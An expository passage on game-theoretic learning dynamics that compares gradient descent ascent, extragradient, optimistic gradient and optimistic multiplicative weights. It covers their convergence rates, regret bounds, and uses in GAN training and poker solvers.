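Regret stays low because play spirals outwards. Regret comes only from switching, and the players switch less and less often as the orbit widens. If the orbit kept the same size, the number of turns would be proportional to T, and this argument would give a bound that grows linearly in T. The √T bound is tight, since regret in the example grows at that rate.

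Bailey and Piliouras were fairly confident that the result would also hold in larger zero-sum games and for other FTRL rules. But their proof depends on each player having two actions, which confines the leads to a plane where they can only circle the equilibrium in one direction.

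## How do optimistic and extragradient updates make play settle?

GDA spirals away from the equilibrium of f(x, y) = xy because each player responds to the other's current position, which has changed by the time the response takes effect. Play can settle if both players respond instead to an estimate of their positions after the step. Extragradient, optimistic gradient descent ascent (OGDA) and optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) all do this.

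### The implicit step

These rules approximate an ideal update in which each player uses the gradient at the point where the step will land. On xy this means

x(t+1) = x(t) − η y(t+1),

y(t+1) = y(t) + η x(t+1).

The update is implicit, since the new point appears on both sides. Substituting one line into the other gives

x(t+1) = (x(t) − η y(t)) / (1 + η²),

y(t+1) = (y(t) + η x(t)) / (1 + η²).

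The numerators are the result of a GDA step, which multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². Dividing both coordinates by 1 + η² then divides the squared distance by (1 + η²)². The full update therefore multiplies the squared distance by 1/(1 + η²), or 0.9901 with η = 0.1, so play spirals inwards. The update leads inwards because its reverse is a GDA step with the opposite sign, and such steps always lead outwards.

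This holds for any step size. Optimisation researchers call this method the proximal point method, and Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, trace it to papers by Martinet in 1970 and Rockafellar in 1976. It is difficult to compute because each step can require solving a nonlinear system of equations, as Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. Two players would also have to solve that system together, because where a step lands depends on both of them.

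### Extragradient

Korpelevich's extragradient method of 1976 estimates the landing point with an ordinary GDA step. Both players take a trial step to (x′, y′), read the gradient there, and apply it from the starting point:

x′ = x(t) − η y(t), y′ = y(t) + η x(t),

x(t+1) = x(t) − η y′, y(t+1) = y(t) + η x′.

Substituting the first line into the second gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − η y(t) − η² x(t),

y(t+1) = y(t) + η x(t) − η² y(t).

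The last term in each line is new compared with GDA, and it pulls straight towards the equilibrium. The squared distance changes by a factor of

(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴,

because the cross terms cancel as they do for GDA. The sideways movement still adds η², but the pull removes about 2η². With η = 0.1 the factor is 0.9901, the same as for the implicit step to four decimals. From (1, 0), for example, the trial point is (1, 0.1) and the actual step ends at (0.99, 0.1), whose squared distance is 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901. The factor stays below 1 for any η below 1.

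The idea of extrapolation predates the extragradient method. Gidel and colleagues note that Korpelevich credited Polyak with suggesting in 1963 that extrapolated "prices" could give stability.

### Optimistic gradient descent ascent

OGDA, which Popov proposed in 1980, needs no trial step. Each player extrapolates from the last two gradients, on the assumption that the gradient will change by as much again as it just did. If g(t) is the current gradient, the estimate of the next one is g(t) + (g(t) − g(t−1)), or 2g(t) − g(t−1). On xy the rule becomes

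x(t+1) = x(t) − 2η y(t) + η y(t−1),

y(t+1) = y(t) + 2η x(t) − η x(t−1).

Since y has just changed by about ηx, the correction −η(y(t) − y(t−1)) is about −η²x, the same inward pull as in extragradient. Mokhtari and colleagues prove that for any smooth payoff function, a step of either method differs from the implicit step by an amount that shrinks faster than η².

The exact factor is harder to derive because each OGDA step depends on two earlier points. Writing the pair (x, y) as a single complex number, z = x + iy, helps.

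1. OGDA on xy is then z(t+1) = (1 + 2iη) z(t) − iη z(t−1).
2. A sequence of the form z(t) = λᵗ satisfies this if λ² − (1 + 2iη)λ + iη = 0.
3. The discriminant is (1 + 2iη)² − 4iη = 1 − 4η². Writing s for √(1 − 4η²), the two solutions for η below 1/2 are λ = (1 ± s)/2 + iη.
4. The squared size of λ is (1 ± s)²/4 + η². Because η² = (1 − s²)/4, this simplifies to (1 ± s)/2.

Every run of OGDA is a mixture of these two sequences. With η = 0.1, the minus sign gives a factor of 0.0101, so that part becomes negligible within a few steps. The plus sign gives (1 + √0.96)/2 = 0.9899, which sets the long-run rate. OGDA starts less well because its first step has no earlier gradient to compare with, so that step is plain GDA. From (1, 0), the squared distance is 1.01, 1.0004 and 0.9901 after the first three steps, then falls by about 1% a step.

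| Rule on xy, η = 0.1 | Factor for squared distance, per step | Distance after 1,000 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GDA | 1.0100 | 145 |
| Implicit step | 0.9901 | 0.0069 |
| Extragradient | 0.9901 | 0.0069 |
| OGDA | 0.9899 in the long run | 0.0063 |

OGDA converges for a narrower range of step sizes. De Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, show that on xy, OGDA converges for η below 1/√3 (about 0.58) and can fail to converge above that.

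Using past information does not by itself make play settle. Momentum, a common addition to gradient methods, repeats part of the previous move, whereas OGDA subtracts part of the previous gradient. Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, prove that momentum never converges in bilinear zero-sum games if the players move simultaneously. If they take turns, it can converge, but only if at least one player's momentum is negative. Gidel and colleagues show that taking turns without momentum keeps play within bounds but does not make it approach equilibrium.

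### Optimistic multiplicative weights

In most games the players choose probabilities, and a gradient step can lead outside the valid range. OMWU makes the same correction within MWU. The probability of action i in round t + 1 is proportional to

exp(−η × (L(i) + ℓ(i))),

where L(i) is the action's total loss up to and including round t, and ℓ(i) is its loss in round t. The latest loss counts twice, once as part of the record and once as a forecast of the next loss. When the next loss arrives, it takes the forecast's place. From one round to the next, the exponent therefore changes by −η times twice the latest loss minus the one before, which is OGDA's extrapolation.

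Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) explain in *Training GANs with Optimism* why forecasting the next loss should help. If a learner knew that loss in advance and included it in FTRL, its total regret would be bounded, and only the penalty would contribute to it. Optimistic rules use the latest loss as the forecast, which works well if the losses change slowly.

If Column keeps showing tails in matching pennies, the forecast is always right, and Row stays one round ahead of where MWU would be. With η = 0.1, Row's probability of heads falls to 0.40 after one round and 0.10 after ten, compared with 0.45 and 0.12 under MWU. When both players learn, the forecast makes play spiral in toward equilibrium instead of out. Near equilibrium, MWU behaves like GDA on xy, and OMWU behaves like OGDA on xy. Two OMWU players who start 0.001 from equilibrium are about 0.00008 away after 500 rounds, while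 two MWU players would be 0.012 away.

### From saddle points to no-regret learning

Optimisation researchers already knew that the last iterate can converge. Zhang and Yu credit Korpelevich with a proof that extragradient converges exponentially fast in bilinear games, where the payoff is linear in each player's choice. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020) report in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* that Popov proved OGDA converges, but without a rate, when the payoff is convex in one player's choice and concave in the other's. Online-learning researchers arrived at optimistic updates separately in the early 2010s, as a way to lower regret. In 2015, Syrgkanis and colleagues saw OMWU stabilise in simulations and asked whether it truly converges.

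Daskalakis and colleagues connected the two lines of work. They considered payoffs xᵀAy, where A is a matrix and the players may choose any vectors x and y. They scaled A so that it stretches no vector, required a step size η below a limit that depends on A, and prescribed how to set the first two points. Under these conditions, play ends up within order √η of the set of equilibria. A smaller step size therefore tightens this bound, but the theorem does not give exact convergence at any fixed step size.

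This gap came from the proof, not the method. Liang and Stokes showed in *Interaction Matters* (2018) that if A is square and invertible, OGDA converges exponentially to the exact equilibrium with a step size that does not depend on the desired accuracy. De Montbrun and Renault later removed this condition on A and found the exact rate. If there are many equilibria, OGDA approaches the one closest to its starting point.

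These results left out probabilities, which Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, brought in. They proved that OMWU converges to equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game if

- the game has only one equilibrium,
- both players start from equal probabilities, and
- the step size is fixed and small enough for the game in question.

The proof tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence of current play from equilibrium, which stays constant under continuous-time MWU and rises under discrete-time MWU.

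1. In each round the divergence falls by about η²/2 times a variance, up to an error of order η³. For each player, this is the variance across actions, weighted by their current probabilities, of the extrapolated losses.
2. While the variance is large enough, the divergence falls by at least an amount of order η³ per round. It starts at no more than ln(nm) for players with n and m actions, so this phase lasts at most on the order of ln(nm)/η³ rounds.
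3. A small variance means that the actions in use do about equally well. This can also happen away from equilibrium, for example when both players put almost all their weight on one action. Daskalakis and Panageas show that with a unique equilibrium and a small enough η, the divergence keeps falling until play is near equilibrium.
4. Close to equilibrium the update shrinks distances, as OGDA does on xy, so play converges to the exact equilibrium.

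These conditions may be more restrictive in practice than in theory. If payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the equilibrium is unique with probability one. But if an equilibrium uses two identical actions, the game has infinitely many equilibria, because the player can split the probability between them in any way. Play can start from any point that gives every action a positive probability, but the required step size depends on that point. Daskalakis and Panageas do not say how small the step size must be, and their proof may need a different step size for the final phase. In 2021, Wei and colleagues proved convergence for every step size below a fixed constant, again assuming a unique equilibrium. Even so, convergence can be arbitrarily slow in some games, as *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes.

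Other work went beyond bilinear payoffs. *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (Lei, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) proved that OMWU converges for convex-concave payoffs if play starts near the equilibrium. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) covers a wider class of "coherent" problems, some of which are not convex-concave. Its method is a version of extragradient, despite the word "optimistic" in the title. On one of the paper's example payoff functions, the ordinary method spirals outwards, while the version with the extra step converges.

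### Trials on neural networks

Training generative adversarial networks (GANs) motivated much of this work. In a GAN, one neural network, the generator, produces artificial data, and another, the discriminator, tries to distinguish it from real data. Training is a game between the two networks, and it often oscillates.

Daskalakis and colleagues began with a toy GAN whose generator only had to learn the mean of a distribution, which makes the game a shifted version of xy. Plain gradient training circled the correct mean, while optimistic training converged to it. Momentum, a penalty on the discriminator's gradient and extra discriminator training each narrowed the circles but did not remove them.

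They then trained GANs on 40,000 short artificial DNA sequences drawn from a known distribution, running each method 50 times at each learning rate. Optimistic training came closer to the true distribution than the other gradient methods tested. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, an optimistic version of the training algorithm Adam also scored higher than ordinary Adam on the inception score, a standard measure of image quality.

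Later tests by Gidel and colleagues were less uniform. They trained two kinds of GAN on CIFAR-10, with five runs per method, and obtained these inception scores (higher is better) without averaging:

| Training method | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, both networks updated together | 6.05 | 7.51 |
| Adam with an extragradient step | 6.38 | 7.90 |
| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 | 7.98 |

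Optimistic Adam was the best of the three on the larger network and the worst on the smaller one. Averaging the generator's weights over the run still helped on the larger network, raising the extragradient score from 7.90 to 8.47, although Daskalakis and colleagues had dismissed weight averaging as impractical for neural networks. GAN payoffs are neither bilinear nor convex-concave, so convergence theorems that assume either property do not predict these scores.

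### What each step costs

Extragradient evaluates the gradient twice per step, while OGDA evaluates it once and stores the previous gradient. After 1,000 gradient evaluations per player on xy at η = 0.1, OGDA has taken 1,000 steps and is within 0.0063 of equilibrium. Extragradient has taken 500 steps and is 0.083 away.

This advantage depends on tuning. Zhang and Yu let extragradient's trial and actual steps differ in size, and studied bilinear games in which some directions matter much more than others, such as 100·x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. With the best settings for each method, extragradient needs about a twelfth as many steps as OGDA in these games, and so about a sixth as many gradients. Extragradient's best setting combines a very long trial step with a very short actual one.

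A more basic difference is that extragradient needs the gradient at a trial point, which the players may be able to learn only by playing it. A program that trains against itself can compute this gradient without playing the trial point, but two firms that set prices in a real market would each learn it only if both actually charged the trial prices. Golowich and colleagues consider a version in which the players use every other round to play the trial point, and point out that it is not a no-regret algorithm.

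The extragradient method can have regret that grows linearly with the number of rounds. Suppose a learner picks a number x between −1 and 1, and its loss is x in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds. It plays x = 0 in the first round, where the gradient is 1, and uses that gradient to choose a trial point, which it plays in the second round. The gradient there is 0, so the learner returns to x = 0 and the same two steps repeat. Its total loss stays at 0, while always playing −1 would have given a loss of −1 in every odd round. Its regret after T rounds is therefore T/2.

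OGDA avoids this problem by playing its trial points. Gidel and colleagues describe a version of extragradient that needs only one new gradient per step, because it takes its trial step with the gradient from the previous trial point. If the players face no constraints, the trial points follow exactly the OGDA rule. Each gradient then comes from a point the players actually played and has a lasting effect on later play. In the example above, OGDA would add up the odd-round gradients and soon reach −1.

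### When the other player uses a different rule

The convergence proofs assume that both players use the same rule, because the inward pull on each player comes from the other's movement. On xy, the gradient for the player who picks x is y. If only that player takes an extragradient trial step, y doesn't change, so the second gradient equals the first and the result is a plain GDA step.

A lone OGDA player does somewhat better. If x follows OGDA and y follows GDA, the correction acts only on x, but it almost exactly cancels the outward drift. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows in the long run by a factor of about 1.0001 per step, so the distance grows by about 5% over 1,000 steps. Zhang and Yu's exact conditions rule out convergence for this pair of rules at every step size. Two OGDA players with different step sizes can still converge, because convergence depends only on the product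 of their step sizes.

Forecasts also get less accurate when an opponent changes too much between gradients. GAN developers often train the discriminator for five steps per generator step. In their DNA experiment, Daskalakis and colleagues got better results from optimistic training with one discriminator step than with five. They had expected this because extra steps make the next gradient harder to predict.

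If the game changes between rounds, the optimistic forecast can be wrong even when both players use the same rule. *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (2024) considers games whose payoffs change in a repeating cycle while one equilibrium stays the same. The extragradient version of MWU converges to this equilibrium in every such game, but OMWU fails to do so in at least one. The two methods can also differ without constraints, for example when the payoff alternates between xy and −xy. With η = 0.1, every two rounds the distance from equilibrium falls by 1% under extragradient but rises by 1% under GDA and 3% under OGDA. Extragradient computes both of its gradients from the current payoffs, whereas OGDA's forecast has the wrong sign every time.

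In all these cases, an optimistic player still has a bound on its own regret. For OMWU with losses between 0 and 1, this follows from the bound for MWU.

1. OMWU's probabilities are those of MWU, multiplied by exp(−ηℓ(i)) for the latest loss and rescaled. This raises no probability by more than a factor of exp(η).
2. In each round, OMWU's expected loss is therefore at most exp(η) times what MWU would have lost against the same losses.
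3. With Freund and Schapire's step size, exp(η) equals 1 + √(2 ln n / T), so a useless forecast costs at most √(2 ln n / T) per round.
4. Adding this to the MWU bound gives an average regret of at most 2√(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T.

With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.043, compared with 0.022 for MWU. If the game is zero-sum and the opponent uses MWU, the gap of the average strategies is at most the sum of the two bounds, 0.065, whether or not play settles.

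As with MWU, the regret guarantee for OMWU requires smaller steps for longer play, but OMWU's convergence theorem uses a fixed step size. With η fixed at 0.1, the argument behind the regret guarantee allows an average regret of up to about 0.16 against a hostile opponent, however long play continues. A player who fixes the step size so that play settles therefore gives up some protection against an uncooperative opponent.

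## How fast does play settle, and can it drift away again?

With a step size of η = 0.1, extragradient and OGDA remove about half a percent of the distance to equilibrium per step on f(x, y) = xy, which halves the distance in about 140 steps. On the weaker game a·xy, with a below 1, an extragradient step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η²a² + η⁴a⁴. The distance still shrinks geometrically, but with a = 0.01 it takes about 1.4 million steps to halve.

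A geometric rate therefore says little about where play will be at a given time unless one knows the game. Cai and colleagues distinguish uniform rates, whose constants depend only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs, from rates that hold in every game but with constants that can be arbitrarily bad. When players see the payoffs of all their actions, the main results for zero-sum games are:

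| Strategies | Learning rule | Gap after T rounds | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time average | MWU | Order 1/√T | Uniform |
| Time average | OMWU, OGDA, extragradient | Order 1/T | Uniform |
| Last iterate | Extragradient, OGDA | Order 1/√T | Uniform |
| Last iterate | Accelerated methods | Order 1/T | Uniform |
| Last iterate | OGDA, and OMWU if the equilibrium is unique | Geometric | Game-dependent |

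### Averages at order 1/T

Optimistic learners' average strategies converge faster than those of MWU learners because optimistic learners' combined regret stays bounded when they play each other. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-Point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2021) starts from a standard inequality that shows this. In each round, η times the players' combined regret against any fixed pair of strategies is at most the decrease in their divergence from that pair, plus a term for forecast error, minus a term for how much the players change their strategies. Forecasts are wrong only when strategies change, and the negative term outweighs the resulting error.

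The divergence can fall by no more than its starting value in total. Two OMWU players with n and m actions who start from equal probabilities therefore have a combined regret of at most ln(nm)/η, however long they play. For losses between 0 and 1, the argument holds with η = 1/4. With ten actions each, the combined regret is then at most 4 ln 100, or about 18.4, so the gap of the averages after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.0018, compared with a bound of 0.043 for MWU.

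### Why the last iterate is slower

For smooth convex-concave payoffs without constraints, Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, prove that the last iterate of extragradient converges at order 1/√T, and that this rate is tight. We can see why from the games with payoff a·xy alone. If players may deviate to any number, the duality gap is infinite, so we can instead measure convergence by the length of the gradient, which is a times the distance from equilibrium. (If players may deviate only to points within 1 of equilibrium, the gap is between 1 and √2 times this length.) Suppose play starts at distance 1.

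1. After T steps the distance is about exp(−η²a²T/2), so the gradient has length a · exp(−η²a²T/2).
2. If a is large, the exponential makes this tiny. If a is very small, the gradient was small from the start. The worst case lies in between, at a = 1/(η√T), where the length is about 0.61/(η√T).
3. The average behaves differently because play circles the equilibrium, and points on opposite sides cancel. Each step turns the pair by about ηa radians, which keeps the sum of all T points within about 2/(ηa) of the equilibrium.
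4. Dividing by T and multiplying by a gives a gradient of at most about 2/(ηT) for the average. The strength a has dropped out.

With η = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the gradient lengths are:

| Strength a | At the last iterate | At the time average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻²² | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.0006 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0019 |

The last iterate is far better in the strong game and about a hundred times worse in the middle one. However many rounds are played, there is some game in which the last iterate has only just begun to settle, and a uniform rate must hold for that game too.

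Golowich and colleagues extend the lower bound to every rule that applies the same linear map in each step. The bound does not apply to averaging, because each new point counts for less as play goes on. In their companion paper on no-regret learning, Golowich and colleagues prove the same tight rate for OGDA, again without constraints. For mixed strategies, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) credits the rate to Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) and Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel (2022).

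The proof for OGDA also bounds how far play can drift away again. It shows that at least one of the first T rounds has a gradient of order 1/√T, and that the gradient can grow by at most a constant factor after that round.

### Last iterates at order 1/T

Accelerated methods get around the lower bound by changing the rule over time. One version pulls each extragradient step back towards the starting point, with a weight that fades:

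z(t) = z(0)/(t + 1) + t/(t + 1) · (the result of an extragradient step from z(t−1)).

On a·xy, an extragradient step is a linear map, so applying it to an average of points gives the average of the results. Therefore, z(t) is the average of the first t + 1 points of ordinary extragradient. The players use this average as their current strategy, and their last iterate converges at order 1/T.

A similar trick works for mixed strategies. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) still gives 1/√t as the best rate that covers all matrix games, but players can improve on it by playing averages. Each player runs OMWU privately and plays the average of its private strategies so far. Row then observes Mȳ(t), its losses against Column's average. From these it can compute its losses against Column's latest private strategy, My(t)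 = t·Mȳ(t) − (t − 1)·Mȳ(t−1), and pass them to its own OMWU. The private strategies evolve as if they were being played against each other, and the averages actually played have a gap of at most 18.4/T in the example with ten actions. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* develops this idea into a general method.

The scheme is fragile because both players must follow it from the first round, and because the subtraction multiplies any error in the observed losses by about t.

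### Geometric rates

In matrix games, the last iterate of OGDA eventually converges much faster than 1/√T. Wei and colleagues prove that, with a fixed step size, its distance from the set of equilibria shrinks geometrically, even if there are many equilibria. They prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the equilibrium and OMWU's last iterate also shrinks geometrically if the equilibrium is unique and the step size η is at most 1/8 (for payoffs between −1 and 1).

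In both proofs, a measure of distance from equilibrium falls each round at least in proportion to the players' squared movement, or its equivalent in divergence. The proofs then show that players far from equilibrium must move a lot. For OGDA, the squared movement is at least a constant times the squared distance, which gives a geometric rate from the start. For OMWU, this holds only near equilibrium, and farther away the proof gives a weaker bound, with the divergence falling like 1/t.

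The speed of convergence also depends on the shape of the strategy sets. Mixed strategies form a region with flat sides, but Wei and colleagues construct a bilinear game on a region with a curved boundary where OGDA's distance to equilibrium falls no faster than order 1/t.

The constants can make these guarantees useless in practice. According to Cai and colleagues, the bound for OMWU has a constant of order at least e^(1/δ), where δ is the smallest probability in a fully mixed equilibrium. Taken literally with δ = 0.01, the bound guarantees nothing for the first 10⁴³ rounds. Actual play can converge much faster. In a random game with 32 actions per player, Wei and colleagues saw both OMWU and OGDA converge geometrically within a few hundred thousand rounds, with OGDA generally faster.

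### A game in which OMWU overshoots

The slow convergence of OMWU is not just a weakness of the proofs. Cai and colleagues demonstrate this with a family of games that have only two actions per player. Row's losses are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

Let p be Row's probability of top and q Column's probability of left. Row loses 1/2 + δq with top and 1 − q with bottom. The two losses are equal when q = 1/(2(1 + δ)). Column wins (1/2 + δ)p with left and 1 − p/2 with right, which are equal when p = 1/(1 + δ). Row therefore plays bottom with probability δ/(1 + δ) at the only equilibrium. With δ = 0.01, Row plays bottom about 1% of the time and Column plays left 49.5% of the time.

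Column's payoffs cause the trouble. Left's payoff minus right's is (1 + δ)p − 1, which is at most δ but can be as low as −1. So Column can learn to avoid left within a few rounds, but needs on the order of 1/δ rounds to unlearn this.

Suppose both players start from equal probabilities and use OMWU with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. A continuous-time approximation gives roughly the following course of play.

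By round 130, Row has learned to play top 99% of the time. Until then, right is better for Column, so q falls to 0.07. The duality gap is now only 0.004, because Column's choice hardly matters when Row almost always plays top.

Over the next 2,500 rounds, left is slightly better for Column, and q climbs back to 0.495. Top is better for Row throughout, and its accumulated loss ends up nearly 700 lower than bottom's. Row's probability of playing bottom falls to about 10⁻³⁰.

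Play is now close to equilibrium but drifts away again. As q rises past 0.495, bottom becomes the better action for Row, but top's accumulated lead is so large that Row keeps playing top. The lead shrinks by less than 0.43 per round, so Row takes another 2,500 rounds to reach the point of playing bottom even 1% of the time. Left remains slightly better for Column throughout, and q climbs to 0.92.

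| Round (approx.) | Probability of bottom | Probability of left | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 130 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| 2,700 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 5,200 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

The gap is above 0.1 for about 2,100 of the last 2,500 rounds. Then Row switches to bottom, Column moves away from left, and a new, slightly smaller lap begins. The laps eventually shrink towards the equilibrium. The Kullback–Leibler divergence stays near its starting value of 0.64 throughout the first lap, so the theorem of Wei and colleagues still holds even though the duality gap rises a hundredfold.

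Cai and colleagues prove that for every small enough δ, the gap exceeds a fixed constant at some round of order at least 1/(ηδ). So no bound on the gap of OMWU's last iterate can tend to zero if it depends only on T and the number of actions. The result holds for any fixed step size η below a limit, and smaller steps only make play follow the same course more slowly. They conjecture that decreasing step sizes do not help either. In their simulations with adaptive steps, the laps were smaller but took longer.

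They attribute the overshoot to a lack of forgetfulness, since FTRL rules act on the total of all past losses. The same theorem covers optimistic FTRL with several other common penalties, including the squared Euclidean norm. OGDA also uses Euclidean distances, but it updates from the current strategy. Once Row plays top with probability 1 under OGDA, further losses for bottom have no effect on its later play, so Row starts to move back soon after q passes 0.495.

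Poker programs show a similar pattern. Regret matching plays each action in proportion to its positive accumulated regret. A variant, regret matching⁺, resets negative totals to zero, so an action that did badly long ago can return to play quickly. The two have similar regret guarantees, but the variant performs much better in practice. Cai and colleagues regard this as consistent with their theory.

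### Last, random and best iterates

One bad round is enough to rule out a uniform last-iterate rate, but it says nothing about the other rounds. At round 5,200 of the example, the different measures are far apart:

| Measure | Duality gap |
|---|---|
| Last iterate | 0.43 |
| Random iterate (average gap so far) | 0.13 |
| Best iterate | 0.004 |
| Time average of the strategies | 0.002 |

Cai and colleagues (2025) show that this separation is general. They prove that no uniform random-iterate rate for OMWU can be faster than order 1/log T, even in two-by-two games with a fully mixed equilibrium. This rules out any polynomial rate, such as 1/√T or even T^(−0.01). In their proof, they use the same game and show that a block of order 1/δ rounds with a large gap begins after at most order (1/δ) log(1/δ) rounds. Actual convergence may be worse than the theorem shows, because in the continuous-time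 approximation both slow stages lengthen in proportion to 1/δ, and the average gap stays near 0.13 however small δ is.

The best iterate converges at a uniform rate, T^(−1/6), in two-by-two games with a fully mixed equilibrium. Researchers usually prove best-iterate rates by bounding the average gap. That is impossible here, so the proof depends on how averages and early rounds complement each other.

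### Dynamic regret

The gaps add up to the players' combined dynamic regret, which lets the benchmark action change every round, so the average gap is that regret divided by T. After 5,200 rounds in the example, the combined ordinary regret is at most ln 4/0.1, or about 14, while the combined dynamic regret is about 680.

Still, for any fixed δ, the dynamic regret of OMWU grows more slowly than T. Cai and colleagues bound this regret in games of any size with a fully mixed equilibrium, where δ is now the smallest equilibrium probability. The argument below omits factors that depend on η and the number of actions.

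1. Cut the T rounds into blocks of B rounds, and compare each player with the action that was best at the start of the block.
2. The combined regret against these fixed actions is at most of order 1/δ per block, whatever its length. This is because no action's probability ever falls much below e^(−1/δ), and the time OMWU needs to bring an action back grows only with the logarithm of how rare it has become.
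3. The comparison goes out of date as the strategies move. The squared movements of all rounds together add up to at most a constant, so the total movement over T rounds is at most of order √T. Using outdated comparisons therefore costs at most order B√T overall.
4. The sum T/(Bδ) + B√T is smallest at B = T^(1/4)/√δ, where it is of order T^(3/4)/√δ. Dividing by T gives an average gap of order T^(−1/4)/√δ.

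This bound is poor when δ is tiny, but the early rounds then give a better one. In two-by-two games, play reaches a gap of at most 2δ at the end of its first approach, as in round 130 of the example. The best iterate therefore has a gap of at most the smaller of δ and T^(−1/4)/√δ, up to constants. The worst case is δ = T^(−1/6), where the two are equal.

At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes a million times as many rounds. Nobody has shown that the rate is tight, and it was still open in 2025 whether a polynomial rate holds in larger games. Using the best round also requires recognising it. A program that plays against itself can compute the gap in every round and keep the best pair of strategies, but a player in a real market knows only how much it could gain itself.

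### What OMWU offers in return

OMWU remains attractive because its regret bounds grow only logarithmically with the number of actions, while the constants in OGDA's uniform rate grow polynomially. For example, the step size that Wei and colleagues allow for OGDA is inversely proportional to the payoff matrix's spectral norm (the most it can stretch a vector), which can be as large as the number of actions when payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

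OMWU also does well outside zero-sum games. Cai and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich that when all players use OMWU, each player's total regret grows only as a power of log T. The empirical distribution of play then approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria at a rate of 1/T, up to logarithmic factors.

The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether the user needs the average strategy or the latest one. If a program returns its time averages, OMWU's slow cycling does no harm, and its logarithmic dependence on the number of actions is an advantage. OGDA's uniform last-iterate rate is the better guarantee for a system that acts on its latest strategy, unless there are so many actions that the constants in its bound make it too loose to be useful.

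### Results from 2026

Two recent papers study rules that might combine the strengths of both. Forward-looking best-response multiplicative weights (FLBR-MWU) is a version of extragradient for probabilities. Its trial step is so large that each player nearly best responds to the other, but its actual step is small.

Fasoulakis and colleagues prove that with suitable step sizes, play comes within ε of equilibrium in order (1/ε²) log(1/ε) rounds, with a constant that depends only on the number of actions. In their proof, with n actions per player, the divergence from equilibrium starts at no more than 2 ln n and falls by at least 2η² in every round until play is close enough, so this takes at most ln n/η² rounds. For ten actions and ε = 0.1, the required step size makes this bound about 53,000 rounds. This argument limits the time until play first gets close, but does not by itself show that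 play stays there.

For games with a unique equilibrium, a second theorem gives geometric convergence once play is close to equilibrium, with game-dependent constants. It requires a smaller trial step than the first theorem, so the paper proposes changing the trial step at that point. In the experiments, FLBR-MWU matched and sometimes beat OGDA. But the paper also proves that FLBR-MWU is not a no-regret rule if the players actually have to play the trial steps, with matching pennies as the counterexample. This makes it better suited to computing equilibria than to playing against an unknown opponent.

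Play under ordinary regret matching⁺ can fail to settle even with three actions per player. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) analyses a version with an extragradient step and no step size to tune. The length of the accumulated regret vector sets the step size, so a longer vector means smaller steps. Li and Huang prove that this length grows to a finite limit in every zero-sum matrix game, so the effective step size converges to a positive value.

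They also prove that play converges to a single equilibrium, even if the game has many. This is stronger than proving that the duality gap tends to zero, since play could still keep moving among the equilibria forever. A finite sum of squared movements doesn't guarantee convergence either. For example, the squares of steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to about 1.64, but the steps can cover any distance.

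Near a unique equilibrium, convergence is geometric if the limiting step size is small enough for the game. Li and Huang tested this condition on 216 random games. It held in all 184 games where they could determine the limit numerically, and the median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.000. The rate depends on the game, which they note is unavoidable for a rule that keeps all its past regrets.

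Their analysis also yields a way to monitor progress with little computation. Close to equilibrium, the squared regret length grows in each round by an amount proportional to the squared duality gap, up to constant factors. In two small games, Kuhn and Leduc poker, a corresponding quantity tracked the gap closely. Using it took 126 and 64 times fewer full best-response computations, respectively, than measuring the gap in every round would have.

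## Why do AI developers need the final strategy, and how does regularisation deliver it?

Convergence of the time average is enough when a program can compute its average strategy and play it, as it can in a small game by storing the strategy as a table of probabilities. In a large game, the strategy exists only as the output of a neural network, and averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their strategies.

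Suppose a network has a single weight w and shows heads with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). This probability is 98% at w = 4 and 50% at w = 0, so the average of the two strategies shows heads 74% of the time. The average weight, w = 2, gives 88%. The mismatch can be worse with more weights. If the product of two weights replaces w in the formula, the weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give 98%, but their average, (0, 0), gives 50%.

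A developer could instead keep every past network and draw one at random before each game. A network with 15 million parameters takes up about 60 megabytes, so 100,000 of them would fill 6 terabytes. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (Lee, Kroer and Luo) points out that averaging takes computation and memory even without neural networks, and that with them it is usually not possible. The paper mentions Deep CFR as a workaround from poker. Deep CFR is a neural version of the no-regret method counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), and it trains a separate network to approximate the average strategy. Most developers deploy the last network instead.

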